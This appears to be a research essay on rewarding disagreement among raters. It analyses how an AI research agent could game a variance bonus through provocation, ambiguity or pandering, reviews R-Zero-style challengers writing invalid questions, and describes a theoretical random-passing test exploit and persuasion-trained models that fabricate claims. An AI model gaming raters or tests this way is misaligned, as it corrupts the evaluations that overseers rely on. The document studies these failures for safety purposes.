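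Experts may agree in giving provocative claims lower ratings. In Bao and colleagues' data, one extra point for an idea's probability of being true went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt it, while one extra point for novelty went with a 0.12-point rise. A sweeping claim that looks surprising but probably false should therefore lose support from most raters.

This protects somewhat against provocation, but it also hurts contested insights, which often look improbable to competent people at first. A panel cautious enough to reject every provocation would probably reject many of the proposals the disagreement bonus is meant to rescue.

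### Ambiguity and obscurity

The ambiguous version leaves out what the researchers would measure. A rater who studies model internals may imagine a detector for changes in a model's goals. Another may imagine a study of how goals form during training, and a third may see no proposal at all. Xu and Jurgens note that different groups can interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. An agent can learn to exploit these systematic differences, whereas random misreadings would tend to average out over training.

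*Diverging Preferences* gives an idea of how often ambiguity divides people who compare language models' answers. In the two datasets it covers, labellers diverged on 39% and 24% of the pairs of answers. The researchers examined samples by hand and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, several of which could apply to one case.

| Cause of disagreement | First dataset | Second dataset |
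|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The remaining categories concern refusals, safety and what the model can do. These percentages may not apply to research proposals, because the labellers were judging everyday requests and the vagueness was in the request, not the answer. The causes were also hard to classify, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled new examples.

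In the same work, standard reward models predicted a clear winner with nearly as much confidence when people disagreed as when they agreed. Models that predicted a distribution of ratings were better at recognising divided cases. But such a model learns to predict whatever divided its labellers. These labellers were often divided by length, formatting or a vague request, so an agent could earn a disagreement bonus by changing its layout.

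Obscure writing might also raise some raters' scores directly. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber argues that readers too often judge something profound because they have failed to grasp it. He attributes this partly to their trust in the author's authority. An unknown AI agent has no such authority, but readers can find nonsense profound without it.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, asked 279 students to rate the profundity of ten meaningless sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Two websites had assembled the sentences from buzzwords. The average rating was 2.6 out of 5. About 27% of the students gave average ratings above 3 and 18% below 2, so the sentences divided readers, although most students were in the middle.

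In a later experiment, 114 adults rated similar sentences and some vague real tweets alongside motivational quotations and mundane facts. The quotations had a higher mean rating than the vague statements (3.05 against 2.72), but ratings of the vague statements varied more (a standard deviation of 0.90 against 0.69). If these were scores for proposals, the vague statements would beat the quotations only when λ exceeded about 1.6. The mundane facts had a mean of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so the vague statements would beat them at any λ.

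FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one follow-up to *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. The follow-up's first study found that people prone to seeing patterns in randomness were worse at telling nonsense from sense, but its second was less conclusive. That leaves some doubt about who is most susceptible, but it doesn't overturn the basic finding that many readers rate nonsense as fairly profound.

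Rating aphorisms is very different from rating research. A closer test is *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees scored two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One of the abstracts, chosen at random, had an extra sentence containing an equation that made no sense in context. The equation raised scores by 4.7 points on average. It raised them by 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, but lowered them by 1.3 points among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

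A single sentence therefore produced a gap of about 8 points between the two groups. That is only about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and it is small compared with the differences between individuals. Eriksson recruited the participants online, and 88% of them had a master's degree as their highest qualification, so they were not expert reviewers. He also cites an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Obscure writing probably divides raters most when the panel mixes specialists with outsiders, such as philosophers and engineers scoring the same mathematical proposal.

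A related finding about charts failed to replicate. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that a trivial graph made people more confident that a drug worked, supposedly because graphs look scientific. Dragicevic and Jansen ran four experiments, which FORRT's *Blinded with science* records as a failed replication. Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, the page with their materials, suggests that the chart helped people understand the evidence. So material that looks decorative may sometimes persuade readers by informing them.

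Vague writing might also lower everyone's score instead of dividing the raters. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) tested this with 30 papers by economics PhD students. Two professional editors made each paper easier to understand without changing its meaning. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, without seeing both versions of any paper. They scored the edited versions 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. They spent about five minutes on each paper, which is probably close to the time a rater would spend on one proposal among hundreds.

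This is better evidence about expert judgment than the studies of aphorisms and equations, and it suggests that unclear writing usually lowers an agent's ratings. In an older experiment by Armstrong, which Feld and colleagues mention, experts gave clearer writing lower ratings, but the experiment used only the conclusions of four management papers.

The lower score may not be enough to deter an agent, though. A loss of 0.4 points on their scale is about 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 10. At λ = 1, an ambiguous proposal would make up for this loss if its ambiguity raised the standard deviation of its ratings by 0.36 points. The students' clumsy sentences also weren't written to appeal to different readers for different reasons, but training could select for ambiguity that has this effect.

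### Pleasing one rater

The psychiatrists' ratings in Jafari and colleagues' study are an unusually clear example of how to win over one expert. One of the eight scales measured whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and later explained that they gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 a 2.

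One added sentence could therefore have raised the stricter psychiatrist's score without improving the advice. An agent that met the same panel thousands of times could learn this from the scores alone. Choosing panels at random would make this harder to learn. A reward model trained to imitate one researcher's taste would be especially consistent, and so easier to exploit.

Because a variance bonus gives the most weight to enthusiastic raters, an agent gains most by appealing to a rater who already favours the proposal. If four raters give the same score and a fifth gives a higher one, each extra point from the fifth raises the overall score by 0.2 points under the mean rule, 0.6 under a variance bonus with λ = 1, and a full point under the champion rule.

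When the raters are language models, superficial changes may be enough to shift their scores. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research automation, describes work in which rephrasing and repackaging a paper substantially raised the scores that AI reviewers gave it. Making a panel of models disagree may be harder than raising one model's score. Bao and colleagues had three models from 2025 rate the scientists' ideas, and their scores clustered just above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. A developer who used such models as raters would have little disagreement to reward, useful or not.

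### Which imitations suit which rule?

To compare the imitations, suppose the five versions receive the scores below, which also include the solid proposal A from earlier. The insight has the same scores as proposal B, and the provocation has the same scores as proposal C. The other scores are guesses. None of the ambiguous version's scores is very high, because experts tend to mark down unclear writing.

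| Version | Scores | Mean rule | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Champion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid proposal A | 7, 7, 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 7.32 | 7.63 | 8 |
| Contested insight | 9, 9, 8, 3, 4 | 6.6 | 7.89 | 9.18 | 9 |
| Taking a side | 8, 8, 7, 3, 3 | 5.8 | 6.96 | 8.12 | 8 |
| Provocation | 10, 9, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 6.84 | 8.69 | 10 |
| Ambiguity | 8, 7, 4, 3, 3 | 5 | 6.05 | 7.10 | 8 |
| One rater's taste | 10, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 5.8 | 6.87 | 7.94 | 10 |

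Taking a side in one of a field's old disputes works well under a variance bonus, which rewards large groups of raters at both ends of the scale. It also keeps working from one training round to the next, because such disputes rarely end that quickly. It works less well under the champion rule, since agreeing with a camp may win several good scores but no exceptional one.

Catering to one rater works best under the champion rule, which ignores the other four. Provocation can work under either rule, but it is riskier because it fails under both if it impresses no rater.

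Ambiguity is the weakest option in this table, though it does better under the champion rule, where one generous reading is enough. An agent could also write a vague proposal that each camp reads as support for its own side. That would raise the mean score and reduce disagreement, so it would exploit the mean rule rather than a variance bonus.

### No intention required

An agent could learn to divide its raters without wanting to mislead anyone, or even knowing that its field has rival camps. Suppose it writes eight proposals about hidden goals, and one happens to open by declaring that behavioural tests are useless. If that proposal scores 8.12 and the others average 7, training makes such openings more common, and after enough rounds the agent may take sides habitually.

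Training can make a model more divisive only if some answers divide raters more than others, and ordinary models already differ in this way. Jafari and colleagues compared four models that nobody had trained to divide psychiatrists. On the scale for the limits of AI, the psychiatrists' scores for GPT-5's answers were on average 0.92 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4's, the next most divisive. If one model's drafts also differ in how much they divide raters, a disagreement bonus can select the more divisive ones.

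A text can also impress people when no author meant anything by it. The websites that supplied Pennycook and colleagues' sentences shuffled buzzwords into grammatical order, and more than a quarter of the students still gave the results an average rating above "fairly profound".

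## What happened when other AI systems were rewarded for uncertainty or disagreement?

Researchers have trained two other kinds of AI system on rewards much like a variance bonus. Some game-playing agents earn extra reward for reaching situations that a model can't predict, or that several models predict differently. Some language models earn reward for writing questions that another model answers inconsistently. The designers rewarded uncertainty because it often points to something worth learning, but the systems could also find it where there was nothing to learn.

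### The noisy-TV problem

An agent learning to play a video game normally gets its reward from the game's score. In some games, points are so rare that an agent acting at random may never earn any, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In one version, a second model predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent gets a bonus whenever the prediction is wrong. Predictions should be worst in places the agent has rarely visited and improve as it returns, so the bonus fades and the agent moves on.

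*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the *noisy-TV problem*, a thought experiment about an agent that earns a bonus for seeing things it can't predict. The agent finds a television showing static. Because it can never learn to predict the next frame, it keeps earning the bonus for as long as it watches. Tossing a coin repeatedly would work equally well.

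Burda and colleagues give four reasons why a prediction may be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar situations, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack information it needs, or training may have failed to find the best predictor available. Only the first suggests that a situation is worth exploring, but a bonus for prediction error rewards all four. A bonus for variance in raters' scores has the same weakness, because it rewards disagreement caused by a misreading as much as disagreement about substance.

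They solved this by giving the model a prediction target with no randomness. They generated a neural network at random, froze it, and trained the model to predict its output for each frame the agent saw. The same frame always produces the same output, so the model's errors come mostly from unfamiliarity. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are rare, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Earlier agents that learned without human demonstrations had found about half. Rewarding errors worked well once the researchers had removed the main source of useless errors, but it is hard to see how anyone could remove taste and misreading from experts' scores in the same way.

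### Why disagreement between predictors fades

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, tried a different remedy, rewarding disagreement itself. They trained five models to predict the result of each action. The models started from different random settings, and each learned from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The agent's bonus was the variance of the five predictions.

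In a familiar place, all five models have enough data to predict the outcome, so they agree. In an unfamiliar place, their predictions differ. They also disagree about the television at first, but their predictions converge as they see more frames. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, and all five are estimating the same average. If the frames have variance σ² and each model has in effect averaged n of them, the variance between the models is about σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the squared error of each prediction stays near σ².

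Pathak and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error was still higher for the 1s at the end of training, but the reward for disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a three-dimensional maze, agents trained with the two rewards did about equally well, but the disagreement agent did better when the maze contained a television whose channel the agents could change.

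So rewarding disagreement can solve the noisy-TV problem. It worked here because the models were all trained to predict the same thing and new observations kept correcting their predictions. Experts scoring proposals aren't all predicting the same thing, and their scores aren't continually corrected by what happens.

Suppose each expert has a personal average score for some type of proposal, such as a careful replication. Scores from a thousand replications would give a very precise estimate of each expert's average, but they would not bring the averages closer together. The variance between the experts would settle at the variance of their personal averages rather than zero. An expert who values novelty and one who values rigour can disagree indefinitely, and Ward and colleagues' finding that biomedical experts have real and stable preferences suggests that many do. The same applies if a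 philosopher and an engineer consistently read a phrase in different ways.

Some disagreement between experts fades, as it did when researchers in a study by Baig and colleagues discussed proposals in pairs. But raters in a training loop usually have no such discussion and never see the results of the proposed experiment.

Developers should interpret disagreement between reward models differently depending on how they trained the models. If they train five reward models on the pooled scores of all their raters, the models will behave like Pathak and colleagues' predictors. All five will learn the average score, and they will disagree only where they lack data. If a proposal reliably gets two nines and three twos, every model will eventually predict a score of about 5, and the disagreement will disappear. If developers instead train a separate model of each rater, more data will make the division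 between raters clearer, including any part of it that comes from taste.

### Rewarding questions that split a model's answers

Language models that write their own training questions face a similar problem. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started with two copies of the same model. One, the challenger, wrote mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answered them. No human supplied any questions or answers.

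The solver answered each question ten times, and the system treated its most common answer as correct. If p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward was

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repeating similar questions. The reward is highest when exactly half the answers match and zero when all of them do. The idea was that a solver learns most from questions it gets right about half the time. Once the challenger had trained on this reward, it wrote 8,000 new questions. The system kept those on which between three and seven of the ten answers matched, and trained the solver to give the majority answer. Then the cycle began again.

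Over three rounds, the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1. A solver that practised on questions from an untrained challenger reached only 45.0, so training the challenger to find divisive questions helped. The score fell to 46.5 in the fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier.

Meanwhile, the solver's majority answers became less accurate. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and compared the majority answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. By that measure, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check, with 500 questions and a Gemini model as the judge, found a steeper drop over the same rounds, from 71% to 49%. Measured accuracy therefore depends on the questions and the judge, but it fell in both checks.

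Two other papers report the same pattern. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used the R-Zero reward with a larger model and human-checked reference answers, and accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a fall from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay, a system that writes questions about images and uses a similar reward.

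### How much of the decline did the reward cause?

Huang and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to harder questions. In support, they tested the solver from the end of the first round on questions from each round, and it scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's. But ambiguous questions would also lower the score, because a solver that interpreted a question differently from GPT-4o would get no credit, so the test can't show whether the questions became harder or worse.

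In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge whether 200 questions from each R-Zero round were valid. A question was invalid if, for example, it had an ambiguous definition, left out a necessary condition or made contradictory assumptions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was 49% in the tenth. Li and colleagues don't count ambiguous and contradictory questions separately, so it isn't clear how often the challenger was exploiting ambiguity.

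The filter on the solver's training questions made things worse. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions because they assumed these would produce very little agreement. One likely reason so few of the questions were valid is that a question with two natural readings can split the answers evenly between them, which earns the challenger the highest reward and also gets the question through the filter.

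*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward because it "captures only how confused the solver is". That criticism was about teaching models to use tools, but it also explains these results. The challenger earns the same reward whether the solver is confused because a question is difficult or because it makes no sense.

Leaving the invalid questions in the training set removed nearly all the benefit of training. Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions while trying to keep their difficulty the same. The model averaged 46.2 on seven benchmarks before training, 46.5 after training on the original set, and 49.9 after training on the repaired set.

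Still, the reward probably isn't the only cause of the falling accuracy. The solver trains on its own majority answers, so its mistakes can accumulate even if the questions are good. By the tenth round of R-Zero, the majority answer was right on only about 2% of valid questions. Wei, Ding and colleagues also found that a solver trained with better-targeted practice and a stricter filter got 75% of the same fifth-round questions right, instead of 65%. So some of the decline must come from how the solver learned. But *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that labels questions from an existing collection, and its labels became more accurate with each round. That suggests a model can learn from its own answers without such a decline, although the system differs from R-Zero in other ways too.

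Inaccurate answers don't fully explain why the solver's benchmark scores eventually fall, either. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its majority answers were still right, while the largest kept improving until that figure was 49%. The researchers suspect that models also suffer from training only on their own output, which can make their work less varied and amplify their biases.

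Changing the reward changed the questions, which is the strongest evidence against the original reward. Li and colleagues first trained the solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. They then gave the challenger a negative reward if the solver called a question invalid in more than half of its responses. Otherwise, the challenger could earn a reward for splitting the solver's answers, provided the question wasn't a variant of one it had asked in the same batch. The share of valid questions started at 88% and stayed between 94.5% and 97.5% from the fourth round to the tenth. By the tenth round, the solver's average score was 51.9, compared with 34.6 under R-Zero. When the researchers removed the validity check but kept the repetition check, performance eventually collapsed.

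GPT-5.6-Sol both supplied the labels and judged the final questions, so some of the improvement in validity may reflect what that model tends to accept. The benchmark scores don't have this problem. The solver was only a moderately good judge, which is also encouraging. Its average accuracy on valid and invalid questions was 65% at the start and 73% in the tenth round, compared with 50% for accepting every question.

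Other systems have kept the reward for uncertainty but tied questions to something outside the solver. In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger's reward depends on the variance of the solver's answers, but the correct answer comes from a document. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes a system that verifies questions before using them. The share that passed rose from almost zero to about half during training. Penalties need some care, because the question-writer stopped producing valid questions in a variant that gave it a negative reward for formatting errors.

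A check of this kind could catch a research proposal that never explains what the researchers would measure. It would help less in judging a contested insight. A mathematics question with two readings is flawed, and a competent solver can often see why. But when experts disagree about whether a proposal's central assumption is true, there may be no agreed answer to train a checker on.

### Rewarding disagreement between several solvers

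R-Zero rewards a model for disagreeing with itself, which is more like random error than a dispute between raters. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) came closer to a panel of raters by adding a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two were the same R-Zero model, with one set to vary its answers more than the other, and the third was a Llama model from a different developer. Each solver answered a question ten times, and its most common answer became its vote.

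The disagreement reward was the entropy of the three agents' votes, a measure of how evenly the votes were spread. Selvendran and Zhang scaled it to run from 0 when all three agreed to 1 when all three differed. A two-to-one split earned 0.58. They added half of this reward to the usual reward for uncertainty, so disagreement was the smaller part of the total.

The challenger did learn to produce disagreement. Over eight batches of training, the average disagreement reward rose from 0.609 to 0.718. If all three solvers voted on every question, the published averages and standard deviations imply roughly this mix:

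| Votes of the three solvers | Disagreement reward | First batch | Eighth batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 17% | 7% |
| Two against one | 0.58 | 51% | 51% |
| All different | 1 | 31% | 42% |

The growth was in questions that produced three different answers. On these questions, the two copies of the R-Zero model disagreed with each other, so the challenger was finding questions on which a single model gave unstable answers, as well as differences between two developers' models. If a question has one right answer, at least two of the three votes must be wrong. The increase could mean that the challenger was writing harder questions, or that more of them had no clear answer. Selvendran and Zhang didn't measure how many were valid.

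The solver trained on these questions averaged 45.69 on three sets of competition problems, 1.34 points higher than the R-Zero solver used for comparison. It gained between 1.2 and 1.5 points on each set. Its score on easier school problems fell by 0.6 points, which Selvendran and Zhang attribute to the challenger writing fewer routine questions.

This is evidence that a reward for disagreement can help, at least in a subject where questions have right answers. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the new solver had one more round of training than the one it was compared with. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a second round with the ordinary reward added about 0.4 points, though on a different mix of benchmarks. The improvement also came from a single round. R-Zero's scores rose for three rounds, even as its questions got worse, and then began to fall. Selvendran and Zhang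 acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their reward avoids a similar collapse.

### A test that passes at random

A theoretical argument suggests how far a sufficiently capable challenger could go. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles. As the challenger, it added a bug to a piece of software and supplied tests that a correct repair had to pass. As the solver, it tried to repair the bug, usually eight times.

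The challenger earned most for bugs that the solver fixed rarely but not never. Its reward was 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, with a penalty of −0.8 if all or none did. If each attempt has a true probability p of succeeding, the challenger's average reward over eight attempts works out as

average reward = 1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸].

This is highest, at about 0.37, when p is about 0.26. Wei, Sun and colleagues put the best value of p at around 0.2. The challenger can earn a positive reward only if some attempts succeed and others fail, although the formula doesn't reward disagreement directly.

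In an appendix, Wei, Sun and colleagues point out that the challenger could earn its best reward without writing an interesting bug. It could write a test that generates a random number and passes with probability p. The solver's success would then not depend on its work, so the solver would learn nothing. They call this a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best for the challenger whatever the solver does.

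Simple rules don't prevent it. If the tests must give the same result every time, the challenger can base the result on a random-looking number computed from the text of the solver's code, so the same code always gets the same result. If the original, working software must pass, the challenger can write the test to detect that software and pass it. If the challenger can't change the tests, it can hide the random failure in the software and make the code so obscure that the solver can't find it. In this last case the strategy isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could still make the software worse, but the solver has no reason to.

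The equivalent for a research agent would be a proposal that each of five raters scores either 10 or 1 with equal probability, whatever its merits. Its mean score would be 5.5 on average, and its standard deviation about 3.9. With a bonus of one standard deviation (λ = 1), it would earn about 9.4, slightly more than the 9.18 for the contested insight B. Under the champion rule it would earn about 9.7, compared with B's 9, because the chance that all five raters would give it a 1 is only 1 in 32.

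The two cases differ in several ways, most of them reassuring. An agent can add a random number generator to a test, but it can't randomize an expert's scores that way. It has to find wording that some experts will score very high and others very low. Raters can also respond to the trick. The random test passes or fails regardless of what the solver does, but experts who notice that a proposal is empty can give it a 1, and if all five do, there is no disagreement to reward.

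A research agent has an easier task in one respect, though. It doesn't need randomness if its raters already differ in predictable ways. Nobody trains the raters to stop disagreeing, whereas a solver keeps training and may eventually master a difficult question.

Wei, Sun and colleagues describe another strategy that needs much less freedom. A challenger could choose one kind of problem and adjust a single feature to keep it difficult, such as asking for the product of two numbers and making the numbers longer as the solver improves. Something similar seems to have happened in R-Zero. Li and colleagues found that by the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of the sample they examined. The challenger avoided the penalty for repetition by changing the wording and the numbers, so that the penalty formula counted the most common type as 22 separate groups. A research agent could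 likewise return to the same dispute in proposal after proposal, with a new title and a new model to test each time.

The random test remains a theoretical possibility. Wei, Sun and colleagues don't report that their challenger ever wrote a random test, and their system improved steadily, gaining 10.4 points on one standard software repair benchmark and 7.8 on another. To prevent such tests, they suggest basing problems on real software and stopping training before the challenger has moved far from its original instructions. They also note that even a very capable challenger might not find the strategy if it didn't understand the game it was playing.

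One of their experiments suggests that the danger may sometimes be smaller than the theory implies. They replaced the challenger's reward with one that depended only on whether the bug was valid, not on how often the solver fixed it, and the solver ended up almost as good. They suspect that the success rate, a single number based on eight attempts, was too noisy for the challenger to learn which bugs would be difficult. Scores from five raters would also be noisy, so a research agent would be slower to learn both controversy-seeking and genuine insight. But R-Zero's challenger had only ten answers per question to learn from, yet most of its questions were invalid within five rounds.

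## Do people and models become more divisive when strong reactions are rewarded?

Social media is the largest case in which people write for other people's reactions. Platforms such as Facebook and Twitter (now X) rank posts partly by predicting which ones users will like, share or answer, a practice called *engagement-based ranking*. Reactions bring an author a bigger audience, so they work as a reward. Although none of these platforms gives an explicit variance bonus, and reactions measure attention rather than quality, the same two effects could occur. The ranking may select divisive posts from whatever people write, and authors may learn to write more of them. Only the second effect resembles training a research agent.

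### What the ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured which tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

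The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but when asked whether they wanted more tweets like these, they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological ones.

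Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by picking, from the same twenty or so tweets, the ten each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. But the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A larger pool of tweets might have given a different result. A platform can also favour posts that appeal to people in different political camps, as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did for some of its 9,386 users.

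Of the three feeds, the third is most like an expert panel because it depends on what people say they value. If experts behave like those people, asking for their judgment should remove some of the reward for provocation, but they may still reward an agent for taking their side.

Hostile or negative posts don't always attract the most reactions. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but those expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes drew no more than moderate political ones. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news on Facebook drew fewer reactions and comments than other news, and no more shares, in the six countries it covered.

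### What authors learn to write

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users to test whether people learn from likes and shares to express more outrage. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed about 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how much each user tweeted and the reactions to their other tweets. The effect is small, though it could build up over time. It was weaker among users who had been tweeting longest, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers liked.

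These histories can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect likes. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more and more often. In the second experiment, one group earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead, so the growth in outrage depended on the audience rewarding it.

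The Twitter users also learned from getting more likes than usual more consistently than from getting fewer. Brady and colleagues suggest this is because Twitter displays approval prominently but shows disapproval only as missing likes. Disapproval doesn't count under a champion rule either.

Facebook changed what it rewarded in January 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe the scoring formula. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30. Facebook treated comments as a sign of meaningful contact between people, much as advocates of a variance bonus treat disagreement as a sign of an unusual idea.

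The point system that Hagey and Horwitz describe did not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones, so opponents could raise a post's score by objecting to it. This is the nearest that social media comes to a variance bonus. The chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

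Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked.

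The 80% figure is the party's own estimate, and politicians had reasons to blame Facebook for their tone. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) includes an independent analysis of the Polish parties' official pages, which found that negative posts became more likely to attract many shares after 2018. But the main opposition party had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. Much of the parties' fighting took place on other pages, which the analysis didn't cover. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that the reward changed than that the parties changed in response.

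*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that Facebook's 2018 feed update immediately and lastingly changed the share of political posts people saw, and suggests that these posts did well because they start discussions. The way the feed selects posts could produce this effect even if no one changed what they posted.

The effect also depends on which reaction is rewarded. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* estimated that Joe Biden's Twitter account gained about 45,000 followers after very civil days and 11,000 after very uncivil ones. Donald Trump's incivility also predicted fewer new followers. A politician who learned from new followers might therefore become more polite, even if learning from comments might have made them ruder.

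### Models trained on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on this kind of feedback. The model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, based on a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. Twenty simulated readers, all GPT-4o-mini with different personas, explained their reactions and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the majority's choice. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the readers' explanations.

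The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the task and model. When real people replaced the simulated readers, they preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages containing | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
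| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour (social media) | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The most striking figure in El and Zou's summary is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which reflects Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task while its posts became more popular. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its pitches won only 50.5% of comparisons, so some of the increase could come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from readers' preferences.

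The populist rhetoric is closest to controversy-seeking. In one example, a candidate's vague promise to defend the Constitution became an attack on "the radical progressive left". But the reward depended on the majority's choice, so dividing readers helped a model only when most of them sided with it. El and Zou also measured the messages' content, not how much readers disagreed about them. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that training on approval can make a model less honest than that it can make a model more divisive.

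*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss of honesty in a related experiment. One model acted as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a second played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to identify. Its reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three exchanges. With a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Training also made invented claims more common when the models were tested on selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

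Logical arguments also swayed the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrications. Wei, Desai and colleagues point out that training could therefore favour whatever was easiest to discover and exploit. The same is true of a variance bonus, which rewards disagreement whatever its source. The experiment also shows a risk in the mean rule, because winning over a sceptical rater raises the mean, and this model learned to do that dishonestly. The best remedy the researchers found combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself.

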